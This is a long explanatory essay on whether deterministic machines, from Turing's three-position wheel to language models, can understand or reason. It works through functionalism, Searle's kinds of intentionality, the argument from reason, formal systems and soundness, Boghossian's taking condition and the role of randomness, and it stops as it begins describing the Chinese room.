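# Can a deterministic machine understand or reason?

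## What a deterministic machine is, and what it would mean for it to understand

A digital computer is a physical device that moves from one internal state to another under fixed rules. Some computers now answer questions, write programs and hold conversations, and people readily say that they understand or reason. Philosophers have disagreed since the middle of the twentieth century about whether this can be literally true. Some think a machine with the right organisation would understand as a person does, while others think a computer only manipulates symbols, whose meaning comes from the people who read them. Both camps mostly accept the same account of how a computer works, which can be illustrated with a very small machine.

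### Turing's wheel

The mathematician Alan Turing described a deterministic machine in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A wheel turns 120 degrees once a second, so it has three resting positions. Someone outside can stop it with a lever, and a lamp lights in only one of the three positions. Turing labelled the wheel's positions q1, q2 and q3, the lever's positions i0 (wheel free) and i1 (wheel held), and the lamp's conditions o0 (dark) and o1 (lit). A table of these labels can describe the whole machine.

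| Present position | Next position, lever at i0 | Next position, lever at i1 | Lamp in present position |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | o0 (dark) |
| q2 | q3 | q2 | o0 (dark) |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | o1 (lit) |

The wheel starts at q1. With the lever at i0 for two seconds, it clicks to q2 and then to q3, where the lamp lights. Holding the lever at i1 for the next second keeps the wheel at q3 and the lamp lit. When the lever returns to i0, the next click brings the wheel back to q1 and puts the lamp out. The inputs were i0, i0, i1, i0, and the positions were q1, q2, q3, q3, q1.

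Each step in that run is a state transition, in which the present state and the input together determine the next state. Staying at q3 also counts as a transition. A machine is deterministic when each combination of state and input allows only one next state. The wheel is deterministic because its table has exactly one entry for each combination of position and lever.

Anyone who knows the starting position and the later lever settings can therefore work out every later position. Turing compared this with the French mathematician Laplace's view that a complete description of the universe at one moment would be enough to predict all its future states. He thought predicting the machine was much closer to being practical. In the universe, shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not grow this way in a discrete-state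 machine, Turing's name for anything that works like the wheel, because a wheel that stops slightly short of position q2 still counts as being in q2.

Digital computers are also discrete-state machines, but they have vastly more states. Turing wrote that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000, compared with the wheel's three. He also noted that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine once it has that machine's table. A deterministic machine can still be impossible for a person to predict in practice, because nobody could write out a table as large as the Manchester computer's.

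Turing allowed for computers with a random element, whose instructions include something like throwing a die and storing the result. An observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has such an element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi looks just as random but follows a fixed rule.

### One run, three descriptions

A physicist could describe how the wheel works without mentioning states, in terms of metal, friction, a push on a lever and a current through a filament. In this description, the wheel passes through every angle between q1 and q2 instead of jumping between them. Turing conceded of discrete-state machines that "strictly speaking there are no such machines", because everything moves continuously. He called it a convenient fiction that a light switch is simply on or off.

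The table describes the same run as state transitions. It leaves out the angles and the metal and keeps only which state follows which.

A run can also mean something to somebody. Suppose a swimming coach leaves the lever at i0, so that the lamp lights every third second, and reads each flash as the signal to send off the next swimmer. A chess club has an identical wheel and reads each flash as the end of a player's turn. The two wheels have the same table and move in the same way, and only people's use of the flash differs.

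This is the difference between syntax and semantics. Syntax covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone. A clerk could follow Turing's table, writing "q2" whenever "q1" and "i0" came up together, without knowing that a wheel exists. Semantics covers what symbols mean, refer to or are true of, including the coach's "send off the next swimmer".

Implementation is the relation between an abstract program or automaton, such as the table, and a physical system that runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that the mathematical theory of computation deals only with the abstract side. The relation therefore needs separate study. In *What is functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) gives one condition for it. To implement a table, a physical system must not only match one run of the table but also be such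 that it would have behaved as the table requires if the input had been different. For example, when the wheel moved from q1 to q2, it must be true that a hand on the lever would have kept it at q1.

What the machine is made of matters much less. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a general computer, used wheels and cards, and Turing concluded from this that electricity in modern computers has no theoretical importance.

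That indifference to material is the starting point of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. The table lets us define q3 by its role, as the last of three states that the machine cycles through while the lever is free. The machine stays in its current state while someone holds the lever, and only the last state lights the lamp. This definition also covers an electronic copy of the machine, whereas defining q3 as a certain angle of the wheel would not. Block builds the same kind of definition for a two-state machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s, then applies the method to minds. In a deliberately crude example, pain is the state that is caused by sitting on a tack and that in turn causes anxiety and a cry of "ouch".

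Functionalists likewise treat understanding as a functional state. As Block explains, one version of the view identifies understanding the word "momentum" with the role the word plays in a person's thinking, problem solving and planning. If functionalists are right, a machine could understand even if it were made of silicon or brass. It would need more than the right behaviour, because the causes inside it would also have to stand in the right relations. Critics reply that this definition is too broad. A vast army of people could meet it by steering a robot body together, with each person carrying out one small part of the machine table for a human mind, and many find it hard to believe that such an army would feel pain.

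### Language models

The present debate is mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. The network is a formula with billions of numbers that are set during training.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes the cycle such a model repeats to write text. The network takes the text so far, up to a fixed maximum length, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. A selection procedure picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the cycle repeats. Once the text reaches the maximum length, the oldest token drops out each time a new one is added.

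This stretch of text, the window, corresponds to the wheel's position in Turing's machine, and each new token is a state transition. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) made the comparison exact by showing that any such model is equivalent to a Markov chain with a finite number of states, a process in which the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next. They trained a toy model with only two tokens, 0 and 1, and a maximum window of three tokens. It has fourteen possible windows (two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three), and they wrote out its full 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities. They estimated that the table for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have about 10 to the power of 9,632 non-zero entries.

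Whether a language model is deterministic depends on how it selects each token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so the same context window always leads to the same next token. Conversational systems usually choose at random instead, according to the tokens' probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where a word with a probability of 0.45 takes up 45 per cent of the line. The network fixes the lengths of the pieces before the throw, which is the only random step and adds no information about language.

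One can also count the result of the random draw as an input, like the setting of the lever on Turing's wheel. The context window and this input together then allow only one next state. In ordinary computers, the draw is seldom truly random anyway. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes, computers use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed procedure generates. The random draw therefore does little to distinguish language models from Turing's wheel.

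The same three descriptions apply here: currents in chips, one window following another, and sentences that mean something to a reader. Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in the training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a sentence is typical, not that it is true. This point concerns what training rewards and leaves open what the network comes to contain as a result.

### Thirst, French and the lawn

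The coach gave the lamp its meaning, but a person's thoughts do not seem to get their meaning that way. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which is different from having an intention. A belief about rain has this property, and so do hopes, fears, memories, maps and sentences.

The American philosopher John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), uses three sentences to separate three cases. In the first, someone who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty". If that is true, the speaker has a thirst, which is about something because it involves a desire to drink. This is original intentionality, which Searle calls intrinsic. A thing has it when it is about something and does not get this aboutness from someone else's use or interpretation.

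The next sentence, that the French "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", is also literally true. But the same sounds could have meant something else, or nothing. They have this meaning because French speakers use them that way, so their intentionality is derived.

Finally, someone might say of dry grass, "My lawn is thirsty." The lawn lacks water, as a thirsty person does, and the speaker describes it as if it were thirsty too. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, and he insists that it is not a kind of intentionality, though it is convenient to list it with the other two. He also says that his thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature and his carburettor "knows" when to enrich the mixture, and he considers such talk harmless unless someone takes it literally.

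The flash of Turing's lamp has derived intentionality for the coach. A bystander who says that the wheel is trying to get back to q1 speaks of it as Searle speaks of the lawn. Hardly anyone thinks the wheel has original intentionality, and the dispute is over whether a much larger machine of the same general type could have it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the terms of that dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that all intentionality is derived, and that people ascribe beliefs even to themselves because doing so helps to predict behaviour. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance.

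### Understanding, reasoning, intelligence and consciousness

The words "understand" and "reason" are often used interchangeably, which causes much confusion. To understand a sentence is to grasp what it means and respond because of that meaning, not merely because of the sentence's form. To reason is to draw a conclusion from other claims because they support it. A person can understand a sentence without drawing any conclusion from it.

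Intelligence is how well something copes with problems, and of the four it is the easiest to judge by performance. Turing proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block treats this test as an influential attempt to define intelligence by behaviour.

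Searle explains consciousness with examples rather than a definition. A person becomes conscious on waking from a dreamless sleep and loses consciousness under a general anaesthetic. He also holds that a state can be conscious without having intentionality, since a pain is conscious but is not about anything.

Searle holds that consciousness is the central mental notion, and that intentionality and intelligence can only be fully understood as mental through their relation to it. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whose 1949 lecture Turing quotes, similarly would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written the sonnet.

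Others deny that understanding and consciousness are linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a position on which running a program might produce understanding without consciousness, while a robot might have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language. Dennett suspects that Searle confuses having meaning with being conscious of having it. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious but doubted that anyone needed to solve the mystery before answering the question about machines.

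### Two arguments from "as if"

Suppose that a machine does behave as if it understood. People draw opposite conclusions from this.

Turing's answer to Jefferson is an early source for one of them. He imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it would not scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants that comparison. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day and not a special one. Teachers use such examinations to find out whether a pupil understands something or has merely learnt it by rote. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

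1. Nobody can inspect another person's thoughts, so people judge whether others understand by what they say and do.
2. A machine could in principle answer as well as a person who understands, and keep it up under questioning.
3. To demand more of the machine than of the person is to use a standard by which nobody could know that any other person thinks.
4. So anyone who grants that the person understands should grant that the machine does.

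Turing's own claim was weaker than the last line. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he argued only that most of his critics would accept the test rather than doubt that other people have minds.

Searle reasons the other way:

1. It is literally true that something understands only if there is a mental state in it.
2. Behaviour and mental states can come apart. One can imagine silicon chips that take over a brain's work and keep all the outward behaviour while the conscious life is gone, and patients whom Guillain-Barré syndrome has completely paralysed remain conscious.
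3. So behaving as if one understood is not the same as understanding.
4. Running a program does not by itself supply the missing mental state.
5. So a machine that has nothing but its program behaves as if it understood, and does not understand.

Searle replies that anyone who sees no real difference between as-if and original intentionality will have to find minds everywhere, even in a falling stone, which moves with perfect regularity, as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. He supports the fourth step with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols that mean nothing to him. The argument needs that step because the first three show only that a machine that behaves as if it understood might not understand.

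## Whether a process fixed by physical causes can be reasoning

Searle's argument depends on a claim about programs. Other philosophers have argued more broadly that a process is not reasoning if physical causes fix its every step, even if it always reaches the right answer. On this view no computer could reason, whatever its program. But a human brain may also work entirely by physical causes, in which case the same arguments would imply that people do not reason either.

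### Leibniz's mill

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave an early argument of this kind in section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the argument among the forerunners of the Chinese room. Leibniz imagined a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts that push one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

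This conclusion follows only if looking at the parts would reveal any thinking that went on there. Chess computers give a reason to doubt that it would. A visitor walking through an enlarged chess computer would see currents in wires and no bishops or pawns, although the computer is playing chess. Haugeland (1981) explains in *Semantic engines* that one physical object can be several machines at once. The computer switches currents at one level of description and plays chess at another, and neither description is more correct.

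A defender of Leibniz can answer that an engineer could show, step by step, how the currents produce a game of chess, whereas nobody has shown how moving parts produce an experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to the brain, where someone walking between enlarged neurons would see at best squirts of neurotransmitters. The mill argument is therefore more persuasive about conscious experience than about reasoning, because people can state the correct steps of an inference and check whether a machine takes them.

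### The argument from reason

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, put forward an argument about reasoning itself in *Miracles* (1947). His target was naturalism, the view that nature is all there is and that everything in it happens through natural causes. In outline the argument runs:

1. If irrational causes fully explain a belief, the belief is not rationally held.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes, such as the movements of atoms, fully explain every belief.
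3. So if naturalism is true, nobody holds any belief rationally, and that includes the belief in naturalism.

Ordinary practice gives the opening premise some support. When people learn that a juror believes the accused is guilty only because the juror has a fever, they stop treating the juror's opinion as evidence.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948, objecting that he had failed to distinguish irrational causes from non-rational ones. Irrational causes, such as fever, prejudice and wishful thinking, discredit a belief because people know from experience that such causes tend to produce false beliefs. The movement of atoms in a brain is a non-rational cause, and people have no similar experience of it producing false beliefs.

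She also argued that people judge a piece of reasoning by looking at its premises and asking whether the conclusion follows. They can do this with a written argument without knowing anything about the writer's brain. Finally, she pointed out that someone who asks "why do you believe that?" may want to know what caused the belief or what grounds the believer has for it. An account of nerve impulses may completely explain how the belief came about without giving those grounds. Similarly, the currents in a pocket calculator completely explain why it shows 12 after someone enters 7 + 5, while arithmetic explains why 12 is right.

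Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition, now speaking of non-rational causes and distinguishing two uses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground, which is a reason to think he is ill, since staying in bed did not make him ill. Lewis argued that when somebody reasons, an earlier thought must cause a later one, and must do so because it is a ground for it. But a ground can exist without producing a belief, since a theorem can follow from familiar axioms for centuries before anyone believes it. One thought leads to another in the right way only when the thinker sees that the first is a ground for the second, and Lewis held that naturalism does not allow for this.

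Anscombe wrote in 1981 that Lewis's new version was still open to much criticism but came closer to the real difficulty. It answers her point about different questions, because Lewis now asked how the grounds themselves could affect what a person goes on to think.

The American philosopher Victor Reppert developed the revised argument in *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003), where he divided it into several. The one that bears most directly on machines concerns how thoughts cause other thoughts:

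1. When a person infers, one belief causes another because of its content, which is what the person believes.
2. In a purely physical process, only physical properties such as mass, charge and shape affect what happens next.
3. The content of a belief is not a physical property.
4. So no purely physical process is an inference.

Computers look like an obvious counterexample. In reply, Reppert follows the philosopher William Hasker, who held that a computer merely extends the rationality of the people who design and use it, much as a television set passes on news it did not gather.

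The argument applies to neurons as much as to transistors. Lewis and Reppert accept this and conclude that human reasoning is not a purely physical process. Anyone who believes that people reason using only their brains has to reject one of the premises, and so can no longer use the argument against machines.

### Choosing an end

The philosopher Sasha Mudd makes a related case about action in a 2026 essay for the magazine Aeon, which Science and Culture Today quotes at length. She had heard a computer scientist say that language models are intelligent because they optimise and get better at it with experience. Mudd sees in this the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions", meaning that desires set our goals and we use reason to work out how to reach them. The Philippine Star's *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* (2026) illustrates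 the idea with a navigation program, which finds the quickest route to a place it did not choose.

In Mudd's account, Immanuel Kant thought that reason also lets people ask whether a goal is worthy of them, whether they can will it without contradiction, and whether pursuing it would treat other people as mere tools. She connects this with freedom. A merely mechanical being is driven by earlier states, such as desires and biological impulses, while a rational being can act for the sake of a future that does not exist yet but that it has imagined for itself, such as a repaired friendship or a reformed law.

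When a person acts for the sake of a future friendship, the action is caused by the idea of that friendship they already have. A mechanism can also act on a representation of a future that has not happened. A chess program, for example, compares positions that have not occurred and chooses its move according to which is best.

The chess program does not evaluate whether winning is worthwhile, and this part of Mudd's contrast is harder to dismiss. e-flux (2026) makes a similar distinction about simple neural networks, which can behave purposively because their organisation tends towards a certain condition, without representing a goal as a reason for acting. A follower of Hume would reply that finding the means to a given goal is already reasoning, so a program could reason without questioning its goal. Kantians also disagree about what machines could become. Another essay in Aeon agrees with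 Kant and G. W. F. Hegel that freedom makes people unique, but suggests that by analysing its component parts, people might understand freedom well enough to recreate it in a machine.

Mudd's contrast is a demanding account of what a rational being does. To exclude every machine, Mudd would also have to show that no chain of causes could lead a system to examine its own goals and change them. Upbringing, education and experience seem to lead people to do this.

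### The paradox of mechanical reason

Thomas Hobbes claimed in 1651 that reasoning is nothing but reckoning, or calculation. Haugeland says the idea took three hundred years to catch on partly because of a problem about meaning. Whether a step in thought is reasonable depends on what the thoughts mean, so it seems that something in the head, like a little person, must understand the thoughts and apply the rules of reason to them. But the little person would also have to think, and that thinking would still be unexplained.

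In his later book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), Haugeland called the difficulty the paradox of mechanical reason. It leaves two options for a machine that handles symbols:

1. Suppose that the machine's working parts respond to what the symbols mean. Then it is not really a mechanism, because meanings exert no physical force on anything.
2. Suppose that they ignore what the symbols mean. Then the machine is not reasoning, because what is reasonable depends on meaning.

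Formalists accept that the machine's parts do not respond to meaning, but hold that the machine can still take reasonable steps. They rely on the idea of a formal system, which Haugeland describes as a kind of game defined by its tokens (the pieces), its starting position and the moves allowed in each position. Nothing outside the game affects which moves are legal. Every move is clearly legal or illegal, and a player can check which in a finite number of steps.

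In peg solitaire, for example, a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole, removes the jumped peg, and tries to finish with a single peg in the centre. Haugeland describes another game, in which the player moves 33 dominoes between two baskets, three at a time. Each domino corresponds to a hole on the solitaire board, and moving three dominoes corresponds to one jump, so the games are formally the same although they look nothing alike. So when people say that computers handle symbols by shape alone, "shape" means any physical difference that the rules use to tell tokens apart, including which basket a domino is in.

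Logic can be such a game too. Imagine a device with two slots for strings of letters and a printer. Someone puts "P" in the left slot and "if P then Q" in the right one. The device works as follows:

1. It checks whether the right-hand string begins with the letters "if". If not, it stops.
2. It compares the letters between "if" and "then" with the left-hand string, one at a time. If any letter differs, it stops.
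3. It prints whatever comes after "then", in this case "Q".

Each comparison is a state transition, like each click of Turing's wheel. An engineer could build the device from relays, and it would work the same way whatever "P" and "Q" stood for. They might stand for "it rained last night" and "the streets are wet", or for "this number is divisible by four" and "this number is even".

Logicians can nevertheless prove that the device never moves from true statements to a false one. P and Q can each be true or false, which gives four cases, and logicians count "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false.

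| P | Q | if P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The device needs both "P" and "if P then Q" before it prints anything. Both are true only in the top row, where Q is also true, so the device never prints a falsehood when it starts from two truths. This is a soundness proof, and it shows that the rule is truth-preserving. The result also holds for long chains. Suppose the device adds each string it prints to a store and draws its next pair from there. If everything in the store is true at the start, the first addition is true, so the whole store is still true and the second addition must be true, and so on for any number of steps.

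An equally simple device could take "Q" and "if P then Q" and print "P". In the third row of the table, both of its inputs are true and its output is false. If someone watered the streets on a dry night, this device would still go from "the streets are wet" to "it rained". Both devices are mechanical and neither uses the meaning of its inputs, but a careful person would accept only the first device's steps.

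Haugeland sums up the formalist's discovery as "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He describes formal tokens as both meaningless markers in a game and claims about the world. A soundness proof guarantees that applying the game's rules to true claims produces only true claims.

This answers part of the argument from reason. Lewis doubted that a chain of causes could also be a chain of grounds, but the device produces a chain that is both. A formalist can also reply to Reppert that meaning helps explain what the device does. Each run depends only on shapes, but the engineer chose this rule over the faulty one because it preserves truth, and whether it does depends on what "if" means. A naturalist can say something similar about brains, where natural selection and learning take the engineer's place. Animals whose brains regularly moved from truths to falsehoods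 would often have failed to find food or avoid danger.

### What soundness leaves open

The proof assumes that the strings mean something. It doesn't establish whether they would mean anything without people to read them.

Soundness also determines only which steps are allowed, not which are worth taking. A sound device given only "P" may print "P or Q", "P or R" and so on without end, and never reach anything useful. Haugeland calls the choice among legal moves the control problem and illustrates it with chess. A player has about 30 to 35 legal moves in an average position. Looking five full moves ahead would mean comparing about a quadrillion possibilities, and looking ahead through a whole forty-move game would mean comparing about 10¹²⁰. No computer could do that, so chess programs rely on rules of thumb, such as never trading a queen for a pawn. Such rules are usually right but sometimes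 fail, because giving up the queen is occasionally a brilliant move.

A machine can follow such a rule perfectly and still play badly. This bears on one of the older objections to mechanical reason, which is that stones cannot disobey the laws of physics, whereas people have to work at being reasonable and often fail. Haugeland replies that a machine's parts can obey physics without exception while the machine makes mistakes in chess, because the standards for judging its play are different from the laws that govern its parts.

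Most reasoning is not deductive. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a cough, for example, draws a conclusion that the evidence doesn't guarantee. Haugeland thought that truth was far from enough even for ordinary conversation, because people also expect answers to be relevant and worth giving. He saw no clear way to state rules that would preserve good sense as the rules of logic preserve truth, and considered this one of the deepest challenges for the science of the mind. Language models work without such rules, since training adjusts their numbers and nobody writes their inferences down as a formal system. No soundness proof covers their output, so evidence about how well they reason has to come from tests.

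A critic can deny that the device reasons even where soundness is certain. Searle (2002) grants that he and a digital computer can carry out the same procedure for long division, although only he does so consciously. If both get the right answer by the same steps, the difference between them cannot be the reliability of the steps.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Boghossian (2012) proposes what else reasoning might need. In his first example, he wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The process is quick and takes little effort, but he regards it as something he does, not something that happens to him.

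Under Paul Boghossian's taking condition, a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it because of that. C. S. Lewis had set a similar requirement in 1960, when he wrote of seeing that one thought is a ground for another.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, supports the condition with a case that does not meet it. Whenever a gloomy man thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think that there is much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought triggers the second, but he has not inferred anything, because he does not treat his enjoyment as evidence of suffering. The example shows that sensitivity to content is not enough for inference. Reliability is not obviously enough either, since a man might have a similar habit that happened to lead him only to truths.

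The shape-matching device appears to fail the condition. It prints "Q" when its slots contain "P" and "if P then Q", but nothing in it represents the fact that those two strings support "Q".

### What the Tortoise said

There is a well-known difficulty in asking reasoners to appreciate that their premises support their conclusions. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who taught mathematics at Oxford and also wrote on logic, set it out as a dialogue in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles gives the Tortoise an argument about a triangle:

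- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z, and asks Achilles to force him to. Achilles asks him to grant C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it down, but still does not accept Z. So Achilles needs him to grant D, the claim that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and Achilles is still writing down further claims when the narrator returns some months later.

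The usual lesson is that a rule of inference differs from a premise. Adding premises only makes the list longer, and at some point the reasoner has to move from the list to the conclusion. Without its printing mechanism, the shape-matching device would hold "P" and "if P then Q" without ever producing "Q". Adding a third slot with the string "if P and if P then Q, then Q" would not change this. The complete device does not need that string, because it is built to print "Q" when it holds the other two.

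The taking condition seems to bring the regress back. If taking premises to support a conclusion means believing something like C, the thinker faces the same problem as Achilles. Boghossian distinguishes two forms of this problem. The first concerns how a thinker comes to take the premises as support. If that requires an inference, the new inference requires its own taking, and so on without end. The second concerns how the thinker gets from the taking to the conclusion, since applying a general claim to a particular case looks like a further inference.

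He once thought these problems could not be solved, but now thinks they have answers. He holds that in the basic cases, people have a vivid intellectual impression that whenever such premises are true, such a conclusion must be true as well. They do not infer that the premises support the conclusion. He compares the step from the taking to the conclusion with playing tennis. A player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. This general intention guides each stroke without the player having to work out during the rally what follows from it.

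The tennis example is plausible, but it also helps the case for machine reasoning. A robot could store the same conditional instruction, which could guide its strokes without the robot inferring anything from it. If a state with general content can directly control a person's behaviour, the regress gives no reason to think it could not do the same in a robot. A critic of machine reasoning would have to rely on the vivid impression instead, and argue that a machine cannot have one. The dispute would then be about consciousness again, rather than about whether causes fix the machine's steps.

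### Does the condition exclude machines, or people too?

Boghossian excludes machines on grounds of responsibility rather than the regress. He is interested in the kind of inference people have in mind when they assess someone's rationality, and he gives it three features: the thinker makes the premises a reason for the conclusion, the conclusion then rests on good or bad reasons, and the thinker is responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Nobody is responsible in this way for digesting well or badly. He writes that people do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning, and at best hold their designers, builders or users responsible.

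The same test excludes much else. The piping plover, a shore bird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal it has learnt is harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines new information with stored information. Boghossian does not, because he doubts that the plover could have done otherwise in the way that responsible action requires. He also excludes the processing by which the human visual system produces a three-dimensional image.

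He presents this as a choice of subject, and accepts that content-dependent transitions may well account for what people call inference in animals and machines. His argument therefore shows that machines do not reason in the sense that makes a thinker answerable for the result, but leaves open whether they can reason in the wider sense.

The appeal to responsibility is also weaker than it looks. People do not currently blame machines for bad reasoning, but this might only reflect how simple most machines have been. The underlying requirement is control, which Boghossian describes as being able to reason differently had one thought it desirable. A deterministic system could meet that requirement, provided that a different assessment of its reasoning would have led it to a different conclusion. A stricter requirement, that the thinker could have done otherwise even with exactly the same past,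 would also exclude people if their brains are deterministic.

Quick inferences are harder to reconcile with the view that reasoners take their premises to support their conclusions. Most people who conclude that the streets are wet do not notice themselves thinking that their premises support this. Boghossian also describes a young boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. The boy reasons that she would not have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another. He may not even be able to think that one claim supports another. Boghossian answers that reasoners tacitly take their premises to support their conclusions, just as people act on long-term plans without thinking about them.

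If the taking has to be an explicit thought, the condition excludes most machines and many of the inferences that adults and children make every day. If a tacit taking is enough, critics need a way to tell which systems have one. Quick human inferences come with no feeling of having had the thought, so critics cannot rely on that feeling. They might instead look at what the system would do under other conditions, such as whether it would withdraw the conclusion if someone showed that the premises do not support it. The shape-matching device fails that test because criticism does not affect what it prints, but a more complicated machine might pass.

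Several philosophers think that the condition is wrong even about people. Wright (2012) agrees that the condition leads to trouble if inference is something a whole person does, and concludes that philosophers should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, grants for the sake of argument that takings could exist, but denies that they can explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test, which builds on Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". A good account of inference has to explain why it is similarly odd to say "it rained, so the streets are wet, but that is a bad inference". The shape-matching device could never be in the position of making an inference it considers bad, since it has no opinion about its own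 steps.

The philosopher Mark Richard argues that people are responsible for their inferences even though they do not perform them. In his example, which Boghossian reports, a light will not go on, and someone concludes that he probably pulled a wire loose when changing the bulb. A quick, automatic process that he does not observe produces this conclusion. He is still responsible for it because he can review it, and can then reject a premise or give up the conclusion. On Richard's account, then, a mechanical process can form a belief for which a person is responsible. A machine might also be able to review its beliefs, but one would have to study the particular machine to find out.

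### Randomness does not help

If fixed steps were what kept machines from reasoning, a machine with some randomness would be a better candidate for reasoning. Language models usually pick each word or part of a word partly by chance. Suppose a model receives the text "If it rained last night, the streets are wet. It rained last night. So the streets are". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that it considers only three continuations and scores them 2, 1 and 0. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total, about 11.11, to get the probability of each continuation.

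| Next word | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| slippery | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| dry | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The computer then draws a number between 0 and 1. The next word is "wet" if the number is at most about 0.67, "slippery" if it is between about 0.67 and 0.91, and "dry" if it is higher. If an operator switches off sampling, the model always writes "wet".

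It would be strange to say that the model reasons only when sampling is on. The scores may reflect the premises, since different premises could have given "dry" the highest score, but the drawn number does not. When that number is 0.95, the model's output contradicts the premises for no reason related to rain or streets. Lewis's argument doesn't support randomness either, because a thought that occurs by chance is no more the result of seeing a ground than one that occurs by necessity.

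Randomness does not rule out reasoning either. A mathematician who has two proofs in mind may toss a coin to decide which to write down, and the result is still a proof. Sampling can be useful in a similar way, by leading a model to try an approach it would otherwise have skipped.

The same holds for brains. When a nerve signal reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the synapse only sometimes releases its neurotransmitter, and neuroscientists describe this with probabilities. The brain may still be deterministic, because the probabilities may only reflect molecular movements too fine to track. Quantum physics may add some real chance, but Haugeland remarks that this is no consolation to those who want the mind to intervene in the physical world. If nothing determines an event, then a reason doesn't determine it either. And if reasoning did require an undetermined brain, nobody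 could know whether anyone had ever proved a theorem until physicists and neuroscientists had established whether brains are deterministic.

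## The Chinese room argument and the replies to it

Arguments from physical causes apply to brains as much as to computers. Searle tries to distinguish the two with his Chinese room argument. He objects to the claim, which he calls strong AI, that a machine could understand just because it runs the right program. He does not object to mechanism, since he holds that brains are machines and that they think. He also accepts weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

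### The story programs and the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) took his example from programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale. The programs answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories did not state. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no. If he is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, they will say yes. Schank's programs could give the same answers because they contained a "script", a stock of information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that such a machine literally understood the stories and that its program explained how people understand them.

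Searle tests a theory of mind by imagining that it is true of his own mind. He pictures himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese and unable to tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, along with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with those in another and for choosing which symbols to send back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program".

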